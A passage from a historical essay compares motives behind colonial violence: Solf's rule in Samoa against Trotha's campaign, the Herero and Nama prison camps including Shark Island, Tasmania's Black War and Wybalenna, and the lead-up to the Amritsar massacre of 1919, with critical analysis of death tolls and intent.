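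In Samoa, the planters and naval officers had different plans from Solf's. The planters thought Samoans lazy and wanted forced labour. The naval officers wanted to keep shelling villages from warships and deporting troublesome leaders to distant islands, as they had before annexation. Solf argued that neither group was fit to rule. He wrote that the settlers had "too little education" to follow how a Samoan thought, and he called one naval captain, a personal friend of the Kaiser, "stupid and vain". The harder the settlers pushed to modernise the Samoans, the more firmly Solf and his successor, Erich Schultz, defended Samoan custom.

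Because Solf had staked his reputation on understanding the Samoans, he had a reason to govern through their customs. Steinmetz adds that Solf may also have identified with the Samoans, who competed for titles through skill and oratory instead of simply inheriting them. Such a society could appeal to an educated man without a title who resented aristocrats.

The Samoans gained a good deal from this. Samoa had no colonial troops or German policemen, and the government banned the flogging of Samoans. When Samoans rose against the government in 1904 and 1907, settlers called for more security, but the government refused to militarise the islands, and officials often said that "this is not Southwest Africa".

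Solf still ruled Samoa as a colony, and he protected only the customs that suited him. He abolished the Samoan kingship in 1900 and replaced it with a paramount chief under the German emperor. By custom, a new chief handed out fine mats that he had received from local leaders, which showed that he owed them his position. Solf allowed the ceremony but took over part of the distribution, so that authority would seem to come from the Germans. When a Samoan judge tried to introduce written wills, Schultz overruled him in favour of the traditional spoken wish of a dying chief. Officials addressed the Samoans as children.

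Solf's respect for the Samoans did not extend to everyone. He insisted that the Samoans were better than the Herero and the Nama "in every respect", and the authorities went on flogging Chinese labourers in Samoa until 1912. Solf's reputation did not depend on understanding the Chinese labourers, and he gave them none of the protection he gave the Samoans.

### How much of the killing the rivalry explains

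Steinmetz concedes that nobody can know whether Trotha would have gone as far as genocide without his feud with Leutwein. Trotha wrote his boast a month after the proclamation, and even his letter to Schlieffen came after it, so these letters show how he defended his policy, not why he adopted it. Steinmetz, writing long before Trotha's full diary appeared, also assumed that Trotha had no plan to exterminate the Herero before the battle at the Waterberg, but the diary contains violent entries from July and early August. The feud could have influenced even those entries, since Trotha had already rejected Leutwein's milder approach in June, but none of them mentions it.

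The diary also has gaps. In a 2022 article from Ruhr-Universität Bochum, Häussler says that Trotha used it to record unusual events and left out many of the routines of command. It is therefore a poor guide to how often Trotha thought of Leutwein when he gave orders.

Leutwein's departure is a rough version of the counterfactual test. If Trotha had been cruel mainly to defeat Leutwein, he might have relaxed after winning their rivalry in November. But in December he still refused to negotiate with the Herero, though he may have felt unable to abandon a policy on which he had staked his reputation. His attempts to make terms with the Nama the following spring fit Steinmetz's theory better, since his rival was gone by then, although the war had changed in other ways.

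Other evidence suggests that Trotha cared more about his standing with the Kaiser and the army than about outdoing Leutwein. In a volume written with colleagues, Eckl says that Trotha gave up his general's golden hat in the field only after much coaxing, and that he noted who failed to greet him at railway stations and summoned them afterwards. When the Kaiser telegraphed his thanks to the officers and staff after the Waterberg, Trotha wrote, "Not a word about me." In January 1905 he read that Chancellor Bülow had told parliament that Germany was neither so cruel nor so foolish as to shoot down the whole Herero nation. Trotha took this as a personal insult and wanted to duel him, and the Kaiser had to stop it. This behaviour was also status-seeking, but it had little to do with a reputation for understanding Africans.

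Steinmetz also says that a colony under direct orders from home is no longer a field in the strict sense. He gives South West Africa in 1904 as an example, because the General Staff had taken control. His theory should therefore work best where Berlin left officials alone. But he argues that Trotha kept competing by the colony's rules and began the October policy without consulting anyone.

The two colonies also differed in ways unrelated to their officials. No rising in Samoa came close to the scale of the Herero rising. European writers had long compared Samoans with the ancient Greeks but depicted the Herero as cruel and inhuman. Steinmetz's 2007 book, also called *The Devil's Handwriting*, traces German policy back to such writing and treats competition among officials as one cause among several. The older descriptions could have made Solf's policy easy to defend in Samoa and almost impossible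 to defend for the Herero.

Kiaochow, a small German colony on the Chinese coast, makes a fairer comparison, because policy changed there while the population stayed much the same. Naval officers ran it harshly at first and kept Chinese and Europeans in separate districts. After 1904 a group of translators and missionaries who admired Chinese civilisation gained influence, and in 1909 the German and Chinese governments opened a joint university. But Steinmetz says the change began with the government in Berlin, which wanted China as an ally and replaced a governor who would not treat the Chinese as equal partners in the university. The translators and missionaries helped carry out the new policy, which might have failed without them, but their rivalry with the officers did not start it.

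On this evidence, status-seeking probably hardened Trotha's policy, but it can't fully explain the extermination. Status-seeking can raise or lower violence depending on what earns esteem. Trotha expected the people he wanted to impress to admire ruthlessness, while Solf could outdo his rivals by showing that he understood the Samoans and could rule them without troops. Neither man needed to hate the people he ruled or care about their welfare to compete in this way. If Solf had felt no need to prove the planters wrong, he might have given them the forced labour they wanted, although the cost of the troops to enforce it could have stopped him anyway.

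## The prison camps of German South West Africa, 1905–1908

After the government withdrew Trotha's proclamation in December 1904, the army began to take Herero prisoners instead of shooting them on sight. By the end of 1905 it held more than 13,000. The prisoners had stopped fighting and depended on their captors for food, shelter and permission to leave, so the camps were closer to custody than the desert campaign was. Thousands of prisoners died, and historians disagree about whether anyone in charge wanted them to die.

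The colonial administration destroyed the army's files on the camps in 1915, as South African troops approached. *The angel of death has descended violently among them* (Erichsen, 2005) reconstructs the camps' history from district records, missionaries' letters, diaries and photographs. More recently, Katja Lembke and her collaborators surveyed the most notorious camp, on Shark Island, and mapped its remains, as she reports in the volume by Eckl and colleagues.

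### What the camps were for

Trotha at first put captured Herero in chains. On 14 January 1905 Chancellor Bülow told him to stop, because chains would discourage others from surrendering. Bülow wanted the Herero in concentration camps (*Konzentrationslager*), where they would live under guard and work. Two days later Trotha ordered camps in Windhoek, the capital, and four other towns.

Britain had used the same name for the camps where it interned Boer and African civilians during the South African War. Erichsen believes the Germans borrowed the idea, but Kreienbaum notes in *A Sad Fiasco* that historians have hardly proved this. The British commander, Lord Kitchener, emptied the countryside to cut off guerrillas who were still fighting. The Herero were already beaten, so interning them did little to end a guerrilla war, although the government feared another uprising. Interning the Nama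 made more military sense because some of them fought on until 1908.

Friedrich von Lindequist, who became governor in November 1905, also used the prisoners as hostages. He told those at Swakopmund, a port on the cold Atlantic coast, that he could not improve their conditions until the Herero still in the bush surrendered. The camps were also meant to punish prisoners, above all the Nama.

The colony's need for labour largely determined where the camps stood. The army's supply division distributed prisoners among railway works, harbours, military depots and private firms such as the Woermann shipping line. Private employers paid the government 10 marks a month for each prisoner, and the prisoners received none of it.

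For most of 1905 soldiers caught Herero in violent raids. Lindequist then turned to the Rhenish Mission, a German Protestant society that had worked among the Herero for decades. He promised food and fair treatment to anyone who came to the mission's collection camps, and armed Herero patrols carried the message into the bush. About 11,600 people had reached these camps by March 1907, and many of them had been brought by force. German soldiers then took them to the concentration camps or straight to the railway works.

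On 25 July 1906 officials counted 17,018 prisoners (4,870 men, 7,084 women and 5,064 children). The army classed them all as prisoners of war.

### Food, clothing and medical care

Trotha told his officers to feed the prisoners as long as this did not cut into the soldiers' supplies. If disease broke out, the officers were to move the sick several kilometres away from white settlements and burn the old camp.

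An official list of February 1906 set each prisoner's daily ration at half a kilo of flour or tinned meat, half a kilo of rice or flour, and 30 grams of salt, with meat at most twice a week. A kilo of grain provides enough calories, but people who eat little else get scurvy. Prisoners probably did not always receive the full ration, since several witnesses saw them searching through refuse for food. In Swakopmund more than a thousand people shared a few pots in which to cook raw rice, a food the Herero did not know. Many had hardly any clothes. Heinrich Vedder, a missionary there, wrote to Germany asking for food and clothing.

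Windhoek and Swakopmund had no hospitals for Africans until late 1905. The hospital at Swakopmund housed its African patients between the stables and a sewer. In the inland town of Okahandja, a commander told a missionary that he would do nothing for most of the sick because he had orders to pick out only the strong.

The civilian district commissioner of Swakopmund protested in the middle of 1905 that 399 of about 1,100 prisoners in the army's camp had died between early February and 29 May. He blamed poor food and a lack of clothing, and listed what would keep the prisoners alive, including shelter, more space, shoes, a varied diet and medical attention. He added that none of the Africans detained under his own authority had died since he took up his post in September 1903. His detainees had probably arrived in better health than people who had come starving out of the Omaheke, so the comparison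 exaggerates what care could do, but it still makes the climate a poor excuse. Officials had his list of remedies within months of opening the camps. The army ignored it, and another 165 prisoners died in June.

Prisoners also suffered direct cruelty. Three migrant workers from the Cape Colony swore in August 1906 that soldiers at Swakopmund kicked and thrashed women who fell while carrying loads of iron, while officers looked on. A year earlier, South African transport riders had told the *Cape Argus* about similar treatment at Lüderitz, the southern port. Soldiers raped women prisoners in several camps. A British government report of 1918 contains similar testimony, which needs more caution because Britain was then arguing that Germany should lose the colony. Erichsen has confirmed some of the report's details, and he found one of its witnesses, a transport rider named Noothout, on a German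 list from March 1907.

### How many prisoners died

Death rates varied widely from camp to camp. The figures below come from the records that Erichsen collected.

| Camp | Period | Deaths | Prisoners | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swakopmund | February–May 1905 | 399 | about 1,100 | 36% |
| Windhoek | September 1906 | 252 | about 5,000 | 5% in one month |
| Southern railway (Herero) | January 1906–June 1907 | 1,359 | about 2,000 | 67% |
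| Shark Island (Nama) | September 1906–March 1907 | 1,203 | about 1,780 | 68% |

The army counted 7,682 dead across all the camps. If that is the full toll, a little under 30% of the prisoners died. The army held 13,216 Herero at the end of 1905, the mission collected about 11,600 more, mostly after that date, and at least 2,000 Nama went to Shark Island. That makes nearly 27,000 people, though a few may have escaped and entered the records twice. Some writers conclude that 45% died because they use a total of about 17,000 prisoners, which is too low. It is close to the count of July 1906, which covered a single day and left out Shark Island, everyone who had already died and everyone the Germans captured later.

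Other writers count the 7,682 deaths as Herero only and add 2,000 Nama, which would raise the share of prisoners who died to about 36%. The 1911 census slightly supports this count, since it found about 10,000 fewer Herero than the colony had imprisoned, though some had fled abroad. Both totals may be too low. The official return for the Lüderitz district recorded 2,219 deaths in the year to March 1907, but later railway figures and the number of survivors on Shark Island imply at least 2,700. On this evidence, about a third of all prisoners died.

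A general epidemic cannot explain the prisoners' deaths at Lüderitz. Brigitte Lau, a former head of Namibia's national archives, pointed out that disease killed German soldiers too, but the prisoners died at a far higher rate than the town's white residents. Lüderitz had about 1,000 white residents in 1906 and recorded 66 white deaths that year, 31 of them from typhoid. On the official figures, 656 Nama died on Shark Island in the last three and a half months of that year, roughly a third of those held there.

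### Shark Island

Shark Island is a strip of bare granite in Lüderitz harbour, about 1,200 metres long, and at that time a narrow causeway joined it to the town. The army began sending Herero there in early 1905 to use their labour and keep them far from country they knew. The prisoners lived on its windward tip in tents and in shelters they built from blankets and scraps. By late May missionaries had heard of 191 deaths. Prisoners elsewhere learned about the place, and a railway contractor complained that his workers were running away "solely out of fear" that he might send them south.

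Most of the Nama on Shark Island had surrendered because they were promised their lives and liberty. Estorff made this promise with the authority of the army command, and Hendrik Witbooi's deputy, Samuel Isaak, accepted it after Witbooi died in October 1905. They were on their way home when Lindequist, who thought they deserved punishment, cancelled these terms on 1 December on the Kaiser's orders. The army marched them to the camp at Windhoek, and the escape of 13 Witbooi from there angered the settlers. Colonel Berthold von Deimling, who took command of the troops in mid-1906, wanted to ship the Nama to another German colony. Berlin refused because of the expense, and the authorities chose Shark Island instead. More than 1,700 Nama landed there on 9 September 1906, and others followed.

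The government promised 1,600 Nama prisoners to a harbour technician named Müller, who was blasting rock to build a pier and a breakwater. He used about 300 at a time, men and women, and much of the work meant standing in freezing water. On Christmas Eve he reported that he had only 30 to 40 men left, that seven or eight Nama were dying every day and that 17 had died in one night. He asked for more workers but did not mention better care for those he had. The government told him to attempt a "more thorough exploitation" of the Nama. The project ended in January because too few prisoners could stand.

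Medical ignorance played some part. Nobody had yet identified vitamin C, and the camp doctor, Bofinger, mistook scurvy for an infection spread by dirt. He thought the rations were sufficient and recommended more work. But ignorance is only a partial excuse, because the commissioner at Swakopmund had already asked for a varied diet. Samuel Isaak also told the missionaries that his people had eaten all the shellfish on the island and needed proper food. Missionaries wrote that nobody recovered in the hospital tent, and patients crept out at night to hide among their families.

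Published death rates for the island range from 57% to 90%. The 57% figure is based on a count of 1,032 deaths among 1,795 prisoners. The official record for March 1907 listed 1,203 Nama dead and 573 alive, 1,776 in all. So 1,795 is about right for the number of prisoners, but 1,032 deaths is too low for the whole period and may come from an earlier date. Two-thirds of the Nama had died by March, and officials expected another 123 to die soon.

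The 90% figure is too high for the months on the island. Estorff reported more than 1,900 dead in October 1907, which is close to 90%, but by then the survivors had spent half a year elsewhere. In 1909 officials counted 248 Witbooi and Bethanie, the two largest groups, still in captivity. If a little over 2,000 Nama went to the island, nearly 90% were dead or missing from the records within three years.

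### Who knew, and who objected

Missionaries petitioned for the prisoners from 1905, and from October 1906 they pressed for the Nama to be moved off the island. In September 1906 a German resident of Lüderitz wrote to a newspaper in Königsberg to protest, citing a doctor who expected all the Nama to die within two years. On 13 December Georg Ledebour, a Social Democrat, read the letter aloud in the German parliament and asked how many prisoners had died. Bülow and the colonial director, Bernhard Dernburg, were present. The same day, parliament rejected their request for more money for the colony, and Bülow and the Kaiser dissolved parliament.

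In January 1907 von Zülow, who ran the army's supply base at Lüderitz, argued for moving the prisoners, since most were too weak to escape. According to one missionary, Deimling answered that no Nama would leave while he was in power. But in mid-February Deimling had 230 women and children taken to the mainland and asked the acting governor, Oskar Hintrager, to approve sending them inland. Hintrager told him to put them back, writing that a change of course would look inconsistent to both Africans and whites. He also admitted that the Germans had brought the prisoners there "through trickery", and feared that if freed they would "spread their stories of hate and mistrust". Dernburg received the missionaries' letters that month and forwarded them to Windhoek with advice to take suitable precautions in future.

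While the Nama were on the island, Lindequist wrote that their deportation to another colony could wait, because their numbers might fall in the meantime, which would make the deportation cheaper.

Estorff took command of the colonial troops in early 1907 and saw the island when he escorted Lindequist to Lüderitz. On 8 April he ordered the Nama moved to the Burenkamp, on the edge of the town, and protested to Dernburg. Dernburg then asked Hintrager whether his government had known about conditions on the island, and Hintrager confirmed that it had.

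The death rate fell after the short move, which probably saved many lives. In December 1906, 263 Nama died, nearly a fifth of those then alive. From July to September 1907, 46 died in the Burenkamp, which Erichsen puts at 10 to 20% of the Nama there, or about 3 to 7% a month. That rate was still terrible, and it would have fallen somewhat even without the move because the weakest were already dead.

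In September 1907 the army shipped the survivors north to work at a horse depot near Karibib, and they remained prisoners until South African troops arrived in 1915. The Herero's prisoner-of-war status had ended in April 1908.

### Whether killing was the aim

Zimmerer calls what happened on Shark Island "annihilation through neglect". Erichsen similarly concludes that the deaths were "both planned and accepted". He has strong evidence that officials accepted them. Lindequist foresaw the deaths and saw a benefit in them, and a British military attaché, Colonel Trench, had the impression that the authorities would welcome the extinction of the Witbooi. The evidence for a plan is weaker. The government promised 1,600 Nama to a harbour project, which it would hardly have done if it meant to kill them, unless it intended to work them to death. Müller's dismay at losing them suggests that nobody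 had told him of such an intention.

Hull also attributes what happened in the camps to military routine without outside control. Trotha's order on rations fits this explanation well, since it routinely put prisoners behind soldiers. Shark Island fits less well, because the civilians Lindequist and Hintrager kept the Nama there, while the soldiers Zülow and Estorff, and belatedly Deimling, tried to get at least some of them off. Her point about weak outside control holds up better, because Ledebour's speech did not get anyone off the island for two months.

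The British camps are a reason not to infer intent from the number of dead. Alfred Milner, the British high commissioner in South Africa, had supported internment in 1900. By December 1901 tens of thousands of civilians had died, and he privately called it "a sad fiasco", the phrase Kreienbaum took for his title. Milner wrote that he had realised only in the past two months that the deaths were not a temporary effect of opening the camps in a hurry. Spain also concentrated civilians in Cuba, as the United States did in the Philippines. Kreienbaum puts the deaths there, in South Africa and in German South West Africa at well over 200,000 in total. Crowding malnourished people together spread disease whatever the government wanted. Exiled Tasmanians had earlier died in large numbers at Wybalenna under officials who meant well.

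The British and German authorities differed more in what they did once they knew that prisoners were dying. After the campaigner Emily Hobhouse described the camps to the British public in 1901, the War Office sent a commission to inspect all those that held Boers. By the end of the year Milner was spending nearly all his time on reducing the deaths. The commissioner's warning from Swakopmund reached Windhoek in mid-1905, but prisoners went on dying for years. Unlike Milner, Lindequist could not claim ignorance, because he had been German consul in Cape Town during the South African War and, according to Estorff's memoirs, had seen what such camps did to Boer families. The German authorities may not have meant to kill when they opened the camps, but they kept them open knowing that people were dying there.

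### How much of this needed revenge

Most of these deaths would probably have happened even if nobody had wanted revenge. Officials wanted labour and feared another rising, which was reason enough to intern the Herero. Once the prisoners were in the camps, officials could let them die by avoiding the expense and trouble of providing blankets, fresh food and doctors. Hintrager returned women and children to the island for reasons of prestige and security. Even Lindequist's remark about deportation concerned the cost of shipping. He saw an advantage in the deaths but expressed no wish to see the Nama suffer.

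Revenge had more influence on how the Witbooi became prisoners. If Lindequist and the Kaiser had not wanted to punish them, Samuel Isaak's people might have stayed at home under the terms Estorff had promised. But Lindequist also considered them a security risk and might have broken that promise for that reason alone. Some of the floggings were probably malicious too, but hunger, cold and disease killed far more people than flogging did.

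Indifference could kill workers whom the colony needed because the men who used the prisoners did not own them and lost little when they died, as long as the army could send replacements. An owner who cared only about output would have fed the prisoners. Müller responded to the deaths by asking for more people. Children and the sick had even less protection, because nobody expected useful work from them.

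On 1 February 1907, when two or three white residents of Lüderitz were dying of typhoid each month, the district commissioner ordered that the streets be cleaned and that African servants have roofs and toilets. He required nothing for the prisoners on the island. He was evidently concerned about disease, and contempt for the Nama is the most likely reason he did not extend that concern to them. Without that contempt, he and his colleagues might have acted sooner.

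## Fear and reprisal on a settler frontier: Tasmania, 1824–1832

British colonists in Tasmania, which they called Van Diemen's Land, were often in real danger from the Aboriginal people they killed, whereas the prisoners on Shark Island were no danger to anyone. Fear was one of the colonists' main motives. The Black War began in 1824 and was over in the settled parts of the island by the start of 1832. It almost destroyed the Aboriginal population. Shepherds, convict labourers, settlers, constables and soldiers did most of the killing in small parties, and no single commander drove the war in the way that Trotha drove the one in South West Africa.

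### Sheep country and the abduction of women

Clements (2013) estimates in *Frontier Conflict in Van Diemen's Land* that about 3,500 Aboriginal people lived on the island when the first 49 colonists arrived in 1803. The colonists ran short of food in their first winter and sent convicts to hunt kangaroo, which led to the first significant contacts and some of the first violence. But there were still fewer than 2,000 colonists in 1815, and only a few hundred had gone into the interior.

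The government then began giving large areas of land to free settlers from Britain, making more than 1,000 grants in 1823 alone. By 1824 the colony had over 12,000 people, and their sheep were grazing on the open grassland where Aboriginal bands had hunted. Clements thinks about 1,000 Aboriginal people remained in the eastern half of the island by then. Colonists outnumbered them six to one in the interior, and about a hundred to one at the height of the war.

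In 1822, men outnumbered women six to one among colonists overall and sixteen to one among convicts. Some stockmen at first traded goods for sex with Aboriginal women, but as more men arrived, stockmen increasingly abducted and raped the women. Colonists also took Aboriginal children, often to work for them. Governors condemned the killings and kidnappings in at least six orders between 1808 and 1819, but punished nobody.

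Seal hunters from the islands of Bass Strait, to the north, also raided the coast for women. At Cape Grim in about 1820, according to a witness named Penderoin, sealers lay in wait overnight for people who were gathering seabirds, shot several of them and carried off twelve or fourteen women. The sealers did not want land, so competition for pasture cannot explain their raids. But the raids made that competition worse, because bands that moved inland to escape the sealers ran into the stockmen.

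### Attacks by day and raids by night

From 1824 Aboriginal men attacked the colonists' huts more and more often. Clements says they were resisting the invasion, avenging a growing number of injuries, and in need of food and blankets. They nearly always attacked by day, whereas the colonists usually attacked Aboriginal camps at night. A musket could fire only about three shots in 45 seconds and had a range of about 70 metres, so a lone stockman in the open was vulnerable. A party that fired into a sleeping camp ran much less risk, but could hardly avoid hitting women and children.

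Clements counts at least 450 colonists killed or wounded, about 200 of whom died. Aboriginal deaths are harder to establish because the killers had reason to hide them. Clements estimates that colonists killed more than 600 of the 1,000 Aboriginal people in the war zone, according to *Noted works* (Ryan 2014), a review of the book based on his thesis. *The Black War*, the Australian War Memorial's description of the same book, puts violent Aboriginal deaths at 1,000. The lower figure is safer because Clements thinks 1,000 Aboriginal people lived in the war zone, and some of them survived to surrender.

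Governor George Arthur declared martial law against the Aboriginal people of the settled districts in November 1828, which in effect let soldiers shoot them without fear of prosecution. His council had advised him that terror was the only effective way to make the settlers secure. In October 1830 he sent about 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts in a long cordon to sweep the remaining bands onto a peninsula in the south-east. The cordon, known as the Black Line, captured two people in seven weeks.

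The Line failed to force the surviving bands to surrender, but George Augustus Robinson, a Hobart builder with strong religious convictions, persuaded them to do so. He travelled through the bush with Aboriginal envoys between 1830 and 1834. The Oyster Bay and Big River peoples, who had fought the colonists hardest, surrendered on 31 December 1831, when fewer than thirty of them were left.

### Sex, revenge and land as causes of the war

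Clements tries to describe the war as the people in it experienced it. He calls sexual deprivation a key source of the colonists' violence, and thinks revenge and self-defence became motives later, as Aboriginal attacks increased. Both sides lived in terror of an enemy they seldom saw. He quotes John West, who wrote in 1852 that "dread, detestation and treachery embittered every mind", even among people who had been humane. On this account, the colonists' hatred came largely from the war.

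Lyndall Ryan, who reviewed his book, gives land and government a larger part in her own history, *Tasmanian Aborigines* (2012). The government granted the hunting grounds to settlers, who stocked them with sheep. When the Aboriginal owners resisted, Arthur used the army and the law to remove them. None of this required the men on the frontier to be unusually lustful or vindictive.

Clements better explains why particular men attacked particular camps, but his own figures support Ryan's explanation of why there was a war. Colonists had been abducting women for nearly twenty years before the war began, but by 1824 there were more colonists, occupying more country. Clements says that before then there were too few frontiersmen to start a large conflict. If colonists had brought their sheep but not abducted women, Aboriginal people would still have lost their hunting grounds and would probably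 have fought for them, though perhaps later and with less bitterness.

The abductions were instrumental violence. The men wanted women, and they killed the relatives who got in the way. Malice had little to do with it, but an AI would have no obvious reason to share the men's desire, so the abductions still support the objection to the colonial comparison.

### What counts as a reprisal

Ryan also led a project at the University of Newcastle, in New South Wales, to map frontier massacres across Australia. The map's *Introduction* counts an attack as a massacre if the attackers deliberately killed at least six "relatively undefended" people in a single operation. The researchers chose six because hunting peoples usually lived in groups of about twenty, and a group that lost nearly a third of its members was in immediate danger. The final version of the map, from November 2024, records 438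 massacres between 1788 and 1930, with at least 10,657 dead.

The University of Newcastle's *Statistics* cover a slightly different set of 426 massacres. The victims were Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander people in 412 of them and colonists in 13. Soldiers, police or other agents of the state took part in 52%, which supports Ryan's emphasis on government. Tasmania had 34 massacres with 478 victims, and 29 of the 34 took place in the 1820s. If these figures and Clements's estimate are both roughly right, most Aboriginal people who died in the Black War died in attacks on whole groups.

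The researchers label a massacre a "reprisal" if it followed a specific incident and an "opportunity" if it did not. The project's statistics include no total for either label, so they don't show what share of massacres were reprisals. Reprisals were evidently common, though. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities, the project drew on the work of Jacques Semelin, a French historical sociologist, who found that people usually commit massacres to avenge the death of an important person or the theft of valuable property. On the frontier, any colonist counted as important, and sheep and cattle as valuable.

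A total would not settle much in any case, because the labels are loose, as two entries for 1840 in what is now Victoria show. *Colonial Frontier Massacres* (Ryan, Debenham and colleagues, 2017) classes the poisoning of about 15 people by a hut-keeper named Connell, who had mixed arsenic into their bread, as a reprisal. The only grievance in the entry is that people had been stealing his flour. It classes the shooting of about 20 old men, women and children as an opportunity, though the station hands who shot them had come upon their camp on the way home from a failed search for sheep thieves.

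In 1827, a party led by two army corporals and a field constable killed an estimated 78 Pallittorre men, women and children around Quamby Bluff, Tasmania, in four attacks over 17 days, to avenge the deaths of four colonists, according to the University of Newcastle's *Colonial Frontier Massacre Groups*. Pascoe (2025), in *Colonial Frontier Massacres in Australia, 1788-1930, Groups*, adds that one of the four was known for abducting Pallittorre women. The colonists treated his death as the first offence, but the Pallittorre had reason to see it as a reprisal. The party killed nearly twenty people for each dead colonist, about what one would expect if it had simply meant to clear the district for stock.

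Cape Grim had a similar history. In February 1828, four employees of the Van Diemen's Land Company, a large wool producer, are thought to have killed about 30 Aboriginal people there in reprisal for a raid on the company's sheep. The raid had probably followed the abduction and rape of local women. An entry that gives the dead sheep as the trigger omits the fact that the company kept its flocks on Aboriginal land.

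In the University of Newcastle's *New evidence reveals Aboriginal massacres committed on extensive scale* (2022), Ryan uses the term "genocidal massacre" for a series of massacres by one group of attackers, in reprisal for the killing of a colonist, with the purpose of killing every Aboriginal person in a region. The desire for revenge explains when such a campaign began better than it explains why the attackers wanted the whole region empty.

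However, an interest in land probably did not motivate every reprisal. Many of the men who raided camps in Tasmania were convicts who owned no land and would gain little if a district became safe for sheep. They may have thought only of a friend who had been killed, or of who might be killed next. But their employers gained pasture from the raids and so had little reason to restrain them.

### Panic and threat assessment

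"Fear" here can mean an emotion or a threat assessment. A colonist might panic, or come to hate the people who put him in danger. He might also calmly judge that they would keep attacking until they were dead or gone. That judgment requires no emotion, only something to protect and a belief about what the other side will do, which is why Hobbes could recommend striking first as the reasonable course.

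Charles Wedge, a settler in Victoria, expressed both a wish for revenge and an assessment of danger in one letter. In 1840, Aboriginal men killed an overseer named Patrick Codd to avenge the murder of a warrior. Wedge told his father that the neighbouring squatters, or stock owners, had gone out after them but had not taken as much revenge as they intended. He wrote that the squatters were determined to exterminate "this hostile tribe" unless the government gave them enough protection to live "in comparative security". Because this threat was conditional, unlike the wish for revenge, a few policemen might have saved the tribe if Wedge meant what he wrote. About 20 people died in the reprisal.

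Evidence from across Australia counts against panic as the usual explanation for massacres. The Newcastle researchers found that attackers generally planned a massacre, often knew their victims, and kept silent afterwards. Such planning is consistent with hatred but unusual in a panic. The average number of Aboriginal people killed in a massacre also rose from 21 to 27 after 1860, even though colonists were safer in a fight because they were acquiring rifles with nearly four times the range of a musket. However, the frontier had also moved north into different country by then, which may partly explain the rise.

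Emotional fear probably made the Black War worse by exaggerating the danger. In 1830 Arthur mustered 2,200 men to catch people of whom only a few dozen were still fighting in the settled districts a year later. A calm governor with good information might have seen that the threat was disappearing and decided against the muster. But a calm governor in 1824, facing a thousand people with good reason to resist, might have concluded that he should remove them at once. British officials in India, who remembered the 1857 revolt, reasoned similarly about crowds. The historian A. Dirk Moses has called the demand for safety from all future threats "permanent security".

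Arthur and the settlers could also have reduced the threat by giving back some of the grassland or by hanging a few abductors. They gave back no land and did not punish the abductors. They judged what was a threat by what they wanted to keep, so even the calmest assessment of danger on this frontier depended on an interest in land.

### Wybalenna

After people surrendered, Robinson and Arthur sent them to islands in Bass Strait. The Aboriginal Land Council of Tasmania dates their arrival on Flinders Island, the largest, to November 1831. The first camp there, at The Lagoons, had no fresh water and was prone to flooding. The authorities then built a permanent settlement, Wybalenna, which opened in 1833 or 1834.

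The officials professed goodwill, and some clearly felt it. Clements finds Robinson arrogant but thinks his humanitarian instincts were genuine. In 1832 two Quakers, James Backhouse and George Washington Walker, visited Flinders Island to see how the government was treating the exiles. On this journey Walker watched the commandant, Lieutenant William Darling, question an Aboriginal woman who was living with a sealer. She first refused to go to the settlement. When Darling promised that the sealers would not hurt her, she admitted that they beat her with a rope and that she had refused only out of fear. Walker wrote that from then on she laughed and talked as gaily as the others.

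The following winter, Darling reported deaths from the island every few days. The State Library of New South Wales' *Aborigines of Van Diemen's Land, 1830-1840* lists 22 between 5 June and 14 September 1833. The first three were a baby boy, his mother and his father, who died within ten days of each other. The writer who copied out the list called the mortality "truly dreadful".

According to the University of Tasmania's *Place*, a short history of the site, Wybalenna held 134 people when it opened and 47 when it closed in 1847, a fall of 65%. The number of deaths must have been higher than the drop in population, since the 47 included any children born there and any later arrivals who survived. The opening figure also leaves out everyone who had died in the earlier camps. The writer who copied Darling's list put the total number captured at about 250. If he was right, fewer than one in five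 were left by 1847.

Flinders Council's *Tasmanian Aboriginal History in the Furneaux Region* attributes the deaths to European diseases, homesickness and the trauma of dislocation. The National Museum of Australia's *Residence of the Aborigines, Flinders Island, by John Skinner Prout, 1846* adds poor living conditions and neglect. Nobody can divide the deaths neatly among these causes. Disease would have killed some of the exiles wherever they lived, but the government had moved people from small, scattered bands into one place, where an infection could reach everyone.

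Two-thirds of the Nama on Shark Island died in about seven months, while the population at Wybalenna, on Flinders Island, took some thirteen years to fall by the same proportion. Unlike the Nama, the exiles at Wybalenna did not have to build a harbour in freezing water. Officials who wanted the exiles to live probably slowed the dying, but they did not make custody safe.

The intentions themselves were part of the reason. The government had placed the exiles at Wybalenna to be "civilised and Christianised", which officials believed was good for them. Clements remarks that for many of the exiles, Robinson's mission became like a prison. The officials could see that people were dying and that they longed for home. But sheep now occupied their country, and sending the exiles back would have taken land from the settlers and perhaps restarted the war. Darling could rescue a woman from a sealer,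 but the settlement was the only other place he could offer her.

In 1846 some of the people at Wybalenna petitioned Queen Victoria about conditions there. The next year, the government moved the 47 survivors to Oyster Cove, south of Hobart. Aboriginal Tasmanians have outlived both settlements, and Wybalenna is now Aboriginal land.

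## Amritsar, 1919: a massacre followed by public humiliation

The British in India in 1919 governed a settled population rather than clearing a frontier, and they relied on Indian soldiers and police to do it. Many feared a repeat of 1857, when an uprising that began as a mutiny killed hundreds of Europeans. On 13 April 1919, troops under Brigadier-General Reginald Dyer shot hundreds of people at a banned meeting in Amritsar, a city of about 150,000 in the northern province of Punjab. Six days later, Dyer ordered Indians to crawl along a lane where a mob had beaten a British missionary. Because one officer gave both orders within a week, it is easier than usual to separate the killing from the humiliation and ask what motive each required.

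### The riots and the shooting

The unrest began over the Rowlatt Act of March 1919, which kept wartime powers of detention without trial. Mohandas Gandhi called for civil disobedience, and Amritsar's shops closed twice in peaceful protest. On 9 April Hindus and Muslims celebrated a Hindu festival together, and the bands in the procession played "God Save the King" to the district's chief civil official. The next morning he had two popular local leaders, Saifuddin Kitchlew and Satyapal, taken out of the city under guard.

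A crowd set out for his house, and soldiers fired on it twice near the railway bridges. Troops killed about ten people that day. Rioters in the city killed five Europeans (three bank managers, a railway guard and an army electrician) and burned the town hall and a bank. Marcella Sherwood, a missionary, was cycling to one of her schools when a mob caught her, beat her on the head and left her for dead. Some Hindus picked her up and got her medical help.

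Most of what is known about the official side comes from the Disorders Inquiry Committee (1920), usually called the Hunter Committee after its chairman, a Scottish judge. Its five British members signed a majority report, and its three Indian members signed a minority report. The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist organisation, refused to give evidence while the Punjab's leaders were in prison and held its own inquiry.

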